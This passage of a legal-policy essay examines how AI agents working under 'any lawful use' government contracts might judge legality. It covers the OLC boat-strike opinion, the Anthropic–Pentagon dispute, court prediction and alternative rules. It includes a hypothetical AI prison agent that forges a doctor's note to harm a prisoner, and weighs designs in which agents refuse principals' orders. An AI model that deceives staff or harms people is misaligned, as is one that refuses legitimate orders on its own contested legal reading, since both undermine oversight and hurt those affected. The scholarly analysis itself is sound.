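President George W. Bush had gone further in March 2004, when he renewed a secret surveillance program with only his White House counsel's signature after OLC concluded that it could not support part of the program. He changed course when the FBI director and senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. Such episodes are rare, but in both cases the force of OLC's "binding" advice depended on the President's willingness to follow it.

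### The boat-strike opinion

On July 25, 2025, Trump directed the Pentagon to use force against criminal groups that his administration had designated as terrorists. On August 5, Hegseth ordered strikes, and the first took place on September 2. OLC's written opinion is dated September 5. Judge Paul Engelmayer sets out this chronology in *Opinion & Order* (2026), in a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and others who want to read OLC's opinion.

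According to Watzel's sworn account, OLC gave its advice several weeks before the date on the memorandum, at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House and three agencies, and the memorandum recorded and expanded that advice. The date alone suggests that OLC justified the strikes only after the fact. The White House lawyers who advise the National Security Council had asked for the opinion, and a deputy to the head of OLC signed it. An appendix sets out the facts, which OLC got from the council's staff or other parts of the executive.

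The opinion is still secret, so what the public knows of its reasoning comes from officials and leaks:

- OLC accepted that the United States and its allies are in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The *New York Times*, as summarized in Executive Functions' *Boat Strikes + Drug-related Military Ops*, reported that this premise rests heavily on the White House's own assertions.
- The conflict falls below the level of a "war" that needs a vote of Congress. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this as the main argument, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
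- The strikes are partly a defence of allies such as Mexico and Colombia, according to a *Guardian* report that Raw Story's *DOJ memo clashes with Trump's public story on cartel boat strikes* describes. Trump has mostly justified them as protecting Americans from drugs.
- The President may also attack cartels that the administration has not publicly designated as terrorists, CNN reported, as the ACLU (2025) noted in its request for the document.
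- Troops who take part would not face prosecution, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

If these reports are accurate, much depends on facts that OLC accepted from its client and did not establish itself. Those facts help determine whether a cartel's violence is organized and intense enough to count as an armed conflict. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, said in an interview that nobody can tell whether the strikes are legal without knowing more about those facts. He thought the administration was hurting itself by not explaining its reasoning.

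Members of Congress could read the opinion in November 2025, but The Intercept (2025) reported that the administration put out only 20 copies in a secure room. One senator who read it said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Watzel defends the secrecy, arguing that officials who expected their lawyers' advice to become public would ask for it orally, leave out awkward facts, or not ask at all.

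On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer rejected part of the government's case, holding that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law", the rules it actually applies to the strikes, and so could not withhold it as ordinary legal advice. The U.S. government (2026) had told him that legal advice is "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force. That is true of whether to strike, but harder to accept about whether a strike is lawful, since agencies by custom treat OLC's answer to that question as settled.

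Engelmayer left open whether a separate privilege for presidential communications still protects the document, and ordered the government to tell him who has seen it. On October 27 he refused to withdraw that order. The two sides were still arguing in mid-November. Even if the ACLU wins, the court will not decide whether OLC was right.

### Auditors, inspectors and military lawyers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has contradicted the executive more openly than any other body. When an agency seems to be withholding money illegally, GAO asks the agency for its facts and legal arguments, then publishes a decision.

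In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Transportation Department had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers by suspending its approval of the states' plans. By early August GAO had also found violations involving the Head Start preschool program, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that funds museums and libraries. The administration replied that agencies were reviewing how to run the programs, and GAO accepts that an agency may delay spending for genuine practical reasons. The administration's lawyers also argue that GAO's legal views do not bind the executive, because GAO belongs to the legislative branch.

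A GAO finding therefore does not release any money. The Comptroller General can sue after giving Congress 25 days' notice, but Gene Dodaro, who held the post until December 2025, never did. GAO can offer a reasoned public opinion that is independent of the President, but it answers to Congress, whose spending power is at stake.

Inspectors general work inside agencies and look for waste and misconduct. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military had followed its own targeting guidelines in the boat strikes, according to Executive Functions. That is a narrower question than whether the strikes were legal, because a crew could follow every guideline in a campaign that the President had no power to order. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and their jobs are not secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them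 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by statute. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

Military lawyers can review operations before they begin. NBC News reported that in August 2025, before the first strike on September 2, Colonel Paul Meagher, the top lawyer at the command responsible for Latin America, raised concerns about the plan and his superiors overruled him. By statute, nobody may interfere with the independent advice of the services' most senior lawyers, but commanders and civilian officials can reject it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February, saying he did not want lawyers who tried to be "roadblocks". A group of former military lawyers later published in Just Security the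 advice they thought a commander should have received before the strike.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has argued that once the department's lawyers declare an order lawful, disobeying it becomes a crime. A soldier who refuses an order might get a military judge to rule on it, but risks prison. Michael New, an Army medic, tried this in 1995 by refusing to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. The military courts upheld his conviction and treated the legality of the deployment as a political question.

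Congress can do more than any of these, but only if enough members agree. Most of its votes on the boat strikes favored the President. The Senate defeated a resolution to end the strikes by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, and the House rejected another in December. Members might have voted no because the strikes seemed lawful or useful, or out of loyalty to the President, so the results are poor evidence of what Congress thought about the law. Congress did agree on a smaller demand in its annual defense bill, which withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of the strikes.

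### "Any lawful use"

In 2026, who decides what is lawful became an issue in a dispute over an AI contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

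In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or use an emergency production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

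Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and denied it a fair process. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its model. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of such a risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

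On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

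Both courts ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, without having to decide what "any lawful use" permits. The phrase's effect depends on who decides which uses are lawful. If the Pentagon used one of Anthropic's models to select boats to destroy, it could point to OLC's opinion that the strikes are legal. Anthropic might never learn of this use. According to the California court, the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms there.

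A company that did find out would have standing to sue for breach of contract, but secrecy might still prevent a ruling. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors argued in their defense that the Pentagon had withheld stealth technology they needed to build a warplane on time. The Supreme Court held that judges could not examine this defense without exposing state secrets, so it granted neither side relief.

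Even on a neutral reading, the law may permit the two uses that Anthropic refused. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Surveillance of Americans has legal limits, which courts sometimes enforce. But agencies can buy data about people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine such data into a record of someone's life. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

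The government argues that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a "veto power" over his department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that commanders cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can outlaw autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's executives are unelected. A lawful-use standard also places some limits on the military, since statutes, constitutional rights and the criminal law still apply.

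Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and did not want to approve operations. It offered to disclaim in the contract any right to veto lawful decisions, and to help with a move to another supplier. This answers the complaint about vetoes better than the complaint about uncertainty, because an officer may not know in advance when collecting data becomes "mass" surveillance. But a ban on lethal autonomous warfare is still easier to apply than a ban on unlawful strikes, because the two sides need to agree only on what the system does, not on whether OLC is right about the President's power to order the strikes.

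## Could an AI judge legality by predicting a court's ruling?

An AI agent working under an "any lawful use" contract could accept the Office of Legal Counsel's advice to the Pentagon about what is legal. It would then refuse only what the executive's own lawyers had already ruled out, which is little protection against an executive that breaks the law. In the research agenda at the end of their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways an agent could judge legality for itself.

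An AI agent could judge legality by reading the law and reaching its own conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might arrive at radically unorthodox views, and that an agent ready to act on them could destabilize the legal order. It might also find that the law gives no answer. They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably rule and act on that prediction. A human institution would then keep control over what the law means, and most American lawyers already accept that courts settle disputed legal questions. People can also check a prediction against what the court later does. It is harder to tell whether an agent that reaches its own conclusion is interpreting the law in good faith or rationalizing.

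But they concede, without proposing a solution, that the method is hard to apply to the rules that matter most here. Many rules bind the executive but are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", a phrase they take from Trevor Morrison's study of the Office of Legal Counsel.

### What courts will do in fact

The idea goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897), which defines a legal duty as nothing but a prediction that a court will make people suffer for doing or not doing certain things. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it like a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money.

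Holmes offered the bad man as an aid to studying law and denied that he was being cynical. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people can reject his theory of what law is and still use predictions when they are unsure what the law requires. But they reject the bad man as a model for officials, and write that most people would be terrified of a government whose agents cared only whether their bosses would get into trouble.

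*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts the bad man with people who take what H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view". They use legal rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. Kolt considers it an open question whether researchers can build an AI agent with that attitude.

Holmes wanted to know what courts will do "in fact", but courts dismiss many challenges to executive acts without deciding whether the acts were lawful. In those cases, correctly predicting what the court will do does not establish whether the act was legal.

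### An 8% chance of losing

Suppose a President orders an AI agent to help with a military operation that Congress has not authorized. The agent estimates a 10% chance that a court will ever reach the merits and, if one does, an 80% chance that it will find the operation unlawful. By these estimates, the chance that a court will rule against the operation is 10% of 80%, or 8%.

An agent that asks whether a court will stop the operation goes ahead, because a court almost certainly won't. If it instead asks what a court would hold if it had to decide, it finds an 80% chance that the court would rule the operation unlawful, and refuses. The chance that a court will actually rule against the operation is only 8% because courts will probably not rule at all, and the chance that a court will uphold it is even lower, at 2%.

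Asking whether a court will stop an act can also rank orders backwards, as three invented examples show:

| Order | Chance that a court reaches the merits | Chance that it then finds the act unlawful | Chance of an adverse ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized military operation | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| New tariff that thousands of importers can challenge | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| The same military operation, kept secret | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |

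The agent would treat the tariff as more than twice as risky as the operation, although a court would probably uphold the tariff. It would also become more willing to help with the operation once the government had hidden it from possible plaintiffs. A principal could also make the agent more willing to help by finishing quickly, or by giving each plaintiff just enough to make the case moot.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a hypothetical prison in which the chance of an adverse ruling is almost zero. A prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight says something disrespectful to a guard. To make an example of him, the AI agent that runs the prison forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. His lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and the damage is permanent. The Supreme Court has clearly held that deliberately interfering with prescribed treatment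 in this way violates the Constitution. But the state is immune from suit, the agent deceived the medical staff, and the statute that lets prisoners sue officials allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. A human warden who did the same thing could be sued for damages.

No court is likely to award the prisoner anything, but any lawyer could say what a court would hold if it had to rule on what the agent did. Predicting that hypothetical ruling fully fixes the prediction approach in this case, because judges have decided many similar cases on the merits.

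### How federal judges guess at state law

Federal judges already make hypothetical predictions of this kind. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to apply state law in many disputes between citizens of different states. If the state's highest court has not settled a point, or seems ready to change its mind, the federal judge predicts how that court would rule. Lawyers call this an "*Erie* guess".

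According to *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021), a federal judge predicting a state court's ruling asks how that court would rule if it faced the issue, regardless of whether it ever will. To decide a case in 1957, a federal judge in Kentucky predicted that the state's highest court would change its interpretation of a statute. The legislature repealed the statute three years later, before the state court had an opportunity to do so.

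O'Keefe and colleagues use the *Erie* guess to limit what an AI agent may consider when it predicts a court's ruling. The agent may not assume that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, commit perjury, illegally hide evidence, or persuade the President to pardon it. Any of these might change the result, but none seems to bear on whether the conduct is legal. A federal judge likewise could not base an *Erie* guess on the fact that the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe.

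O'Keefe and colleagues do not say whether the agent should also ignore the odds of dismissal, but their reason for excluding pardons applies equally to standing and mootness. If the agent may not count on a pardon, it should not count on the absence of a plaintiff either. As Justice Kavanaugh stressed in the immigration case, whether a court can review an act is a separate question from whether the act is legal. One could object that bribery and perjury are crimes, while a judge who dismisses a case for lack of standing is applying the law. But a pardon can also be lawful, and O'Keefe and colleagues exclude it anyway.

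Some dismissals do bear on legality, though. The Supreme Court dismissed Walter Nixon's case on the ground that the Senate may choose its own procedure, which is also a reason to think the procedure was lawful. An agent therefore has to check whether a court's reason for dismissing a case concerned the act itself or only the plaintiff and the limits of the judicial role.

*Erie* guesses also give some idea of how well experts predict courts. Clerkin collected 97 cases in which federal judges predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own precedent. State courts later agreed with 46 of these predictions and rejected 21, after an average of about eight years. The other 30 questions had never come up again. The judges were right in 69% of the cases that could be checked, but this is an imperfect measure of their accuracy because a state court may have changed its mind during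 those years. The questions were unusually hard, but the judges had plenty of material to work with.

A wrong prediction about how a court would rule can become permanent. In 1987 a federal appeals court predicted that New York would require the owner of a stolen painting to have searched for it diligently, and ruled against an owner named DeWeerth. New York's highest court rejected that requirement four years later. DeWeerth asked to have the case reopened, but the appeals court refused because it considered the matter closed.

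### Which judges to imagine

An agent that predicts what "a court" would hold has to choose which court. In the dispute over the National Guard in Los Angeles, an agent would have refused to help if it predicted the trial judge's ruling, but gone ahead if it predicted the ruling of the June 2025 appeals panel. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for AI systems in general, which have to work out whose law applies before they can apply it.

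The Supreme Court is the natural court to predict, since its interpretations of federal law bind every other American court. But predicting its rulings largely means predicting how nine people will vote. Some federal judges have made *Erie* guesses by adding up the past votes of individual state justices. The law professor Michael Dorf objects, according to Clerkin, that this makes law look like the personal preferences of whoever is on the bench. Software can model individual justices far more systematically. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) describes a model that learned each sitting justice's preferences and correctly predicted 82% of the outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. An agent that relied on such a model could change its judgment of an order from legal to illegal because a justice had retired.

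Predicting lower courts has the opposite problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes how every law-following AI in the country interprets a statute. One judge's eccentric theory would then have enormous effects, and people would have strong reasons to pressure judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly drawn panels of trial judges from around the country should hear disputes about the law governing these agents. An agent could similarly predict what most such panels would hold. This would make it less dependent on any one judge, though its answer would still shift as Presidents appointed new ones.

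### How much the imagined judges defer

The agent also has to decide how much its imagined judges would defer to the executive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that judges who reviewed a call-up of troops independently would find it unlawful. If they asked only whether the President's view was plausible, the chance might fall to 30%. The agent would refuse to help under the first standard but would help under the second.

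Whether an agent should include judges' deference in its prediction depends on why they defer. In the travel ban case, the Court deferred to the President partly because of what the statute meant, and an agent should keep that kind of deference. But judges also defer because they lack intelligence reports and military expertise, and an agent inside the government may have the reports. Suppose it has read messages in which officials admit that there is no rebellion and that they need a pretext to send troops. A court that never saw those messages might find the President's claim of a rebellion plausible. Since the agent knows the claim is false, it should predict how judges who also knew this would rule.

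The agent's imagined court should see everything the agent has seen. This follows fairly naturally from the rule against illegally hidden evidence, but it goes further because it also covers evidence withheld lawfully, as the government can often do under the state secrets privilege. The agent can learn no more about an act's legality from lawful secrecy than from unlawful secrecy.

Each of these changes, however, makes the imagined court less like any real one. No American judge has had to rule on a President's war with full access to the secret files and no option to dismiss, so it is hard to predict how judges would rule in that position. Many dismiss such cases because they are wary of confronting the President. If they were forced to rule, the same wariness might lead them to uphold the war. An agent that correctly predicted this would be treating the judges' caution as evidence that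 the war was legal.

### Too few rulings, and a skewed sample

To predict a court's ruling, an AI needs past decisions to learn from. The Supreme Court's main merits rulings on presidential wars are more than 160 years old, and it has never ruled on whether a President may end a treaty alone.

A federal judge predicting state law has much more evidence to use than an AI agent predicting a ruling on the President's war powers. In 40% of Clerkin's cases, the judge relied partly on the fact that the law had changed nearly everywhere else. An agent cannot compare the President's war powers across fifty states. It could look at German rulings on military deployments, but those interpret a different constitution.

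The agent would have plenty of other material on war powers, but much of it comes from the President's lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel. If the agent learned from this material, it might predict those lawyers' conclusions and mistake them for a court's. Judicial opinions are imperfect evidence too. Judges often intentionally leave out some of the reasoning behind their decisions, according to the 2026 workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues.

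The cases that do reach the merits may also be unrepresentative. Stiglitz discusses George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory that people tend to settle disputes with an obvious winner, so the cases that go to judgment are mostly close ones. The Supreme Court also tends to take cases in which it wants to reverse the lower court. In the term that Stiglitz studied, the model's average predicted chance of reversal was about 65%.

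Challenges to executive power go through another round of selection, because a judge must first agree to hear them. If courts reach the merits for 10 of 100 similar military operations and find 8 of those 10 unlawful, the rate is 80%, as in the earlier example. But judges may be more willing to hear a case when the act looks outrageous. If they had been forced to rule on the other 90, they might have found only 27 unlawful. The rate for all 100 would then be 35%, and an agent that knew nothing else about an operation should think it more likely lawful than not.

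The bias could also run the other way. Judges who want to avoid telling a President that a war is illegal may dismiss the strongest challenges and rule only when they can uphold what the President did. The dismissed cases would then include more unlawful acts than the decided ones. Nobody can measure which effect is larger, because the dismissed cases have no rulings on the merits to count. The same problem arises in individual disputes such as the ballroom case, where nobody can tell what the five silent justices thought from the views of the judges who addressed the merits.

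A model trained to predict who wins would also fail to separate whether an act is legal from whether a court will hear the case. Stiglitz observes that a case can go one way on the merits and the other way on standing or mootness. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading AI models on the Supreme Court's following term. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the justices resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. Predicting how courts judge legality would require training a model on merits rulings separately, and on many questions of presidential power there are hardly any such rulings.

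Prediction also loses its practical advantage when courts never review an act, because no ruling will show whether the agent predicted correctly. By contrast, state courts eventually tested about two-thirds of the *Erie* guesses in Clerkin's collection. The agent's developers could check its record on reviewable acts and hope that the same skill carries over.

The hypothetical question is therefore most useful where courts have often ruled on the merits but something prevents a ruling this time, as in the prison example. Where there are few rulings, the agent has to work out what a conscientious judge ought to conclude from the text, the history and the practice of past Presidents. This is the independent legal reasoning that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid, and it brings back the risk of unorthodox conclusions. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, suggests that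 even a lower-court judge who believes in predicting higher courts may have a more basic duty to get the law right from first principles. Supreme Court justices have no higher court to predict. An agent asked to support a war on its sixty-first day would be in much the same position, and would have to decide for itself what "hostilities" means.

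## What other rules could an AI use to judge legality?

An agent that cannot predict a ruling must still decide whether to carry out an order. It could work out the law for itself, accept the executive's answer, or refuse only what is plainly illegal. It could also look for agreement among several interpreters, or ask a human lawyer to take responsibility. AI companies have written their own rules, and one scholar wants Congress to approve the riskiest government systems before anyone uses them.

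Two invented orders, each set in a real dispute, show how these rules differ. In the first, on May 2, 2026, the day after the 60-day deadline in the war with Iran, the Navy tells an AI agent to plan the next week of its blockade and choose which ships to stop. In the second, on September 1, 2026, the day after the Supreme Court let work on the White House ballroom continue, the National Park Service tells an agent to schedule the crews raising the frame. The administration maintains that the hostilities with Iran are over and that two statutes allow the ballroom. Critics dispute both claims.

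### The agent's own reading

O'Keefe and colleagues fear that an agent reading the law for itself may reach radically unorthodox conclusions. Even ordinary disagreements are a problem, because the answer can depend on how the agent interprets legal texts. A textualist, for example, goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposivist asks what the legislators were trying to achieve. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the method of interpretation among the decisions that a system's designers have to make.

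A textualist agent might refuse to plan the blockade because the War Powers Resolution covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones. An agent that gave more weight to historical practice might help, since Presidents of both parties have treated a lull in the fighting as the end of a conflict. Both readings are defensible. Whoever chose the agent's method would have largely determined its answer, probably without considering the case of Iran.

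Requiring the agent to give reasons would help people catch bad readings of the law. In American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is legal can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that AI systems should likewise give legally valid justifications. A lawyer could then check whether the agent had dealt with the best contrary arguments. But current techniques for explaining AI outputs are often unreliable, so the agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision.

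Radical conclusions are easier to guard against than subtle bias. If an agent finds that no court, government lawyer or scholar has ever reached the same conclusion, it can treat this as a likely sign of error and consult a human before acting.

### The executive's official opinion

An agent could instead treat the executive's legal position as final. President Trump gave human staff a similar instruction in a February 2025 executive order, which made his and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on all employees in their official duties. This rule is easy to apply, leaves the decision with an elected official, and keeps agencies from acting on different views of the same statute. An agent that followed it would plan the blockade and schedule the crews. It would also have accepted the 2002 torture memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) until the office withdrew it.

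An AI agent that accepts every opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is only as law-abiding as the President's lawyers. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether OLC needs reform to stop officials from using biased opinions to approve harmful uses of AI. A biased opinion does less damage when people carry out the orders, because federal employees are legally protected from being fired for refusing to break the law, and some of them talk to journalists. Replacing them with agents that accept every OLC opinion would remove those obstacles.

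A weaker version of the rule would treat an official opinion as evidence. The agent would give the opinion less weight if the agent could not read it, if it covered a different operation, or if it relied on facts the agent knew to be false. OLC's secret opinion on the boat strikes, which relies on facts that other parts of the executive supplied, would count for less than a published opinion based on undisputed facts.

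### Does a refusal intrude on the President's authority?

Letting an agent reject an official opinion raises a constitutional problem. The President can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, though Presidents usually leave this to the Attorney General and OLC. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether this power is compatible with a statute requiring the executive to use agents that would sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it is, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the present Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

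Congress arguably does not have to pay for AI agents at all, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that it fund only agents that obey the law. Before using an agent, the government would have to prove by a specified test that it obeys the law. A President who disagreed with an agent's refusal could still give the order to a human official. The President's interpretation of the law would still bind the executive branch, and Congress would only have declined to provide one tool for acting on it.

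This argument becomes less convincing as agents replace people. If nobody else can do the work, an agent's refusal amounts to a veto, and it may rest on a private company's reading of the law. The Constitution also limits what Congress can require of the executive, which is why the Supreme Court struck down the Jerusalem passport statute. A requirement that agents refuse clear violations of statutes would be easier to defend than one that let them reject the President's view on an open question about presidential power.

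### The soldier's rule

Military law already has a narrow rule of this kind. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any person of ordinary sense and understanding would know is illegal. Lieutenant William Calley, on trial for the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, said he had been following orders. The judge told the jury that orders were no excuse if they were illegal by this standard. The jury convicted Calley, and the highest military court upheld the verdict in 1973.

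Unless an order is obviously illegal, military courts presume it is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it takes the risk of being wrong. Michael New, an Army medic, took that risk. In the summer of 1995 he learned that his unit would join a United Nations force, and he feared that wearing UN insignia would shift his allegiance from the United States to the UN. His officers tried to reassure him, and he met members of Congress who also had doubts about the mission. On October 10 he reported in his ordinary uniform, without the blue UN cap and shoulder patch. His battalion commander gave him a second chance two hours later, and he refused again. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

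New argued that the insignia violated the Army's uniform regulation and the constitutional ban on accepting gifts from foreign states. He also argued that the deployment was illegal because it was a combat mission, which by statute needed the approval of Congress, and President Clinton had wrongly classified it as noncombatant.

The military judge found that the regulation allowed the insignia on the uniform because they made the troops safer, and that they were not a gift from a foreign government. But he held that the legality of the deployment was a political question. In *United States v. New* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction and decided that the judge, not the military jury, rules on whether an order is lawful.

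New then turned to the civilian courts, but the D.C. Circuit left his conviction in place in *United States ex rel. New v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The judges accepted that a civilian court might be able to hear some of his claims in an ordinary lawsuit. But they thought the political-question doctrine should be broader when a soldier raises them as a defense to a charge of disobedience. They quoted an earlier military court decision that nothing gives a soldier "authority for a self-help remedy of disobedience".

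An agent that followed the soldier's rule would refuse to assassinate the President's rival but would help with the blockade and the ballroom, since serious lawyers defend both. It would not need a theory of war powers. The drawback is that it would nearly always help, because few of the disputes courts avoid involve manifest illegality.

The reasons for trusting a soldier's orders apply only partly to AI agents. A soldier who hesitates under fire can get other soldiers killed, and a medic in the field sees little of the plan and cannot research the law. An agent that schedules construction crews is not under fire and can read every relevant statute before it answers. Designers could judge orders to such an agent by the standard of a competent lawyer instead of a person of ordinary sense, and have the agent refuse whatever nearly every competent lawyer would call illegal.

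The case for the older standard is stronger in combat. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask how anyone could be confident that an adversary would not exploit legal limits that commanders cannot override. If American AI agents stopped planning operations on the sixty-first day of a war, an enemy who knew this could wait until then to attack.

### Agreement among independent interpreters

An agent could collect several readings of the law and refuse an order that is illegal under most of them. The readings could come from different AI models, or from the judges, government lawyers, auditors and scholars who have written about the question.

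The idea is based mathematically on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that five interpreters each get a legal question wrong 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority of them are wrong is only about 6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20%, however many the agent consults.

The weak point is therefore that AI models may not be independent, since they learn from many of the same texts and may share the same errors. Developers could measure how often they do by comparing the models' answers to questions that courts have since settled, but courts have settled few questions about presidential war powers.

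If the interpreters are the eight judges who gave a view on whether the ballroom was lawful, the agent refuses to schedule the crews, because seven of them thought it was probably unlawful. No judge had ruled on the 60-day limit. The administration's lawyers disagreed with many outside specialists about it, so what the agent does depends on which of them the designers count as interpreters. The designers must also decide whether the agent helps or refuses when the interpreters are evenly split.

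### A signed opinion from an accountable human

Another rule would have the agent ask for a written legal opinion instead of judging legality itself. A named lawyer would have to sign the opinion and take responsibility for it, much as the head of a department must personally claim the state secrets privilege. The signature would create a record and give Congress, an inspector general or a later prosecutor someone to question.

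A signature requirement does less if the signer has little to fear. The Senate confirmed Jay Bybee as a federal judge the year after he signed the torture memorandum, before it leaked. Signed opinions also protect the officials who rely on them, so the requirement could make illegal acts safer for those officials. Lawyers who have to sign hundreds of opinions a week may also stop reading them. Congress could reduce these problems by requiring signatures only for grave orders, penalizing signers who know their opinions are false, and having copies sent to its committees.

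The agent would help with both test orders once a lawyer signed, and the administration has lawyers who defend its position in each dispute. Requiring a signature matters more when the government's own lawyers object, as the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) did in 2004 over part of President George W. Bush's secret surveillance program. The White House counsel had signed, so an agent that accepted any senior lawyer's signature would have continued, while one that needed OLC's would have stopped.

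### Rules written by AI companies

Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their models concern the law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to "operate within applicable legal constraints". Users and outside developers cannot switch this rule off, but OpenAI can vary it. OpenAI has since revised the document, and the changes summarized in its *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 do not include any to this rule.

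The rule includes no method for deciding what the law is when lawyers disagree, though other instructions in the document help somewhat. OpenAI tells its models to avoid irreversible steps where they can and to prefer actions that are easy to undo. It also rules out some uses, including mass surveillance and persecution, whether or not a statute permits them.

OpenAI is wary of going much further. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

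Anthropic asks its models to use more judgment. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude gives the model questions for deciding whether someone is using or gaining power legitimately. Is the process fair by widely shared standards, or does it rely on fraud, coercion or getting around legal limits? Can courts, elections or the press hold the person to account? Does the person act openly or depend on concealment?

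Anthropic's questions can be answered even when no court will rule. They also make a model more suspicious of secrecy, which forecasting whether a court will step in does not. But they give mixed results on the two test orders. The administration announced the ballroom publicly and is building it in the middle of Washington, but Congress never specifically voted for it and no court has been able to stop it so far. Trump reported the Iran war to Congress, then avoided the deadline by declaring the hostilities over. Anthropic wrote the questions mainly with illegitimate seizures of power in mind, and neither order is an obvious example.

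The questions also test legitimacy, which differs from legality. A covert operation can be lawful even though it depends on concealment, and a President can act illegally in public.

Critics ask why a company should write such rules at all. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, warns against confusing the transparency of Claude's constitution with institutional legitimacy. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, objects in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic gives its model directions but gives users no assurances and no way to object if the model fails them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* contrasts company rules with law, which the public can help shape by commenting on proposed regulations, contacting legislators and serving on juries.

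OpenAI replies that publishing its rules lets people criticize them, and that it has made many changes in response. Public criticism is a weaker form of control than an election. A plain instruction to obey the law is easier to justify than company rules that go beyond it, because elected legislators wrote the law.

### Approval from Congress

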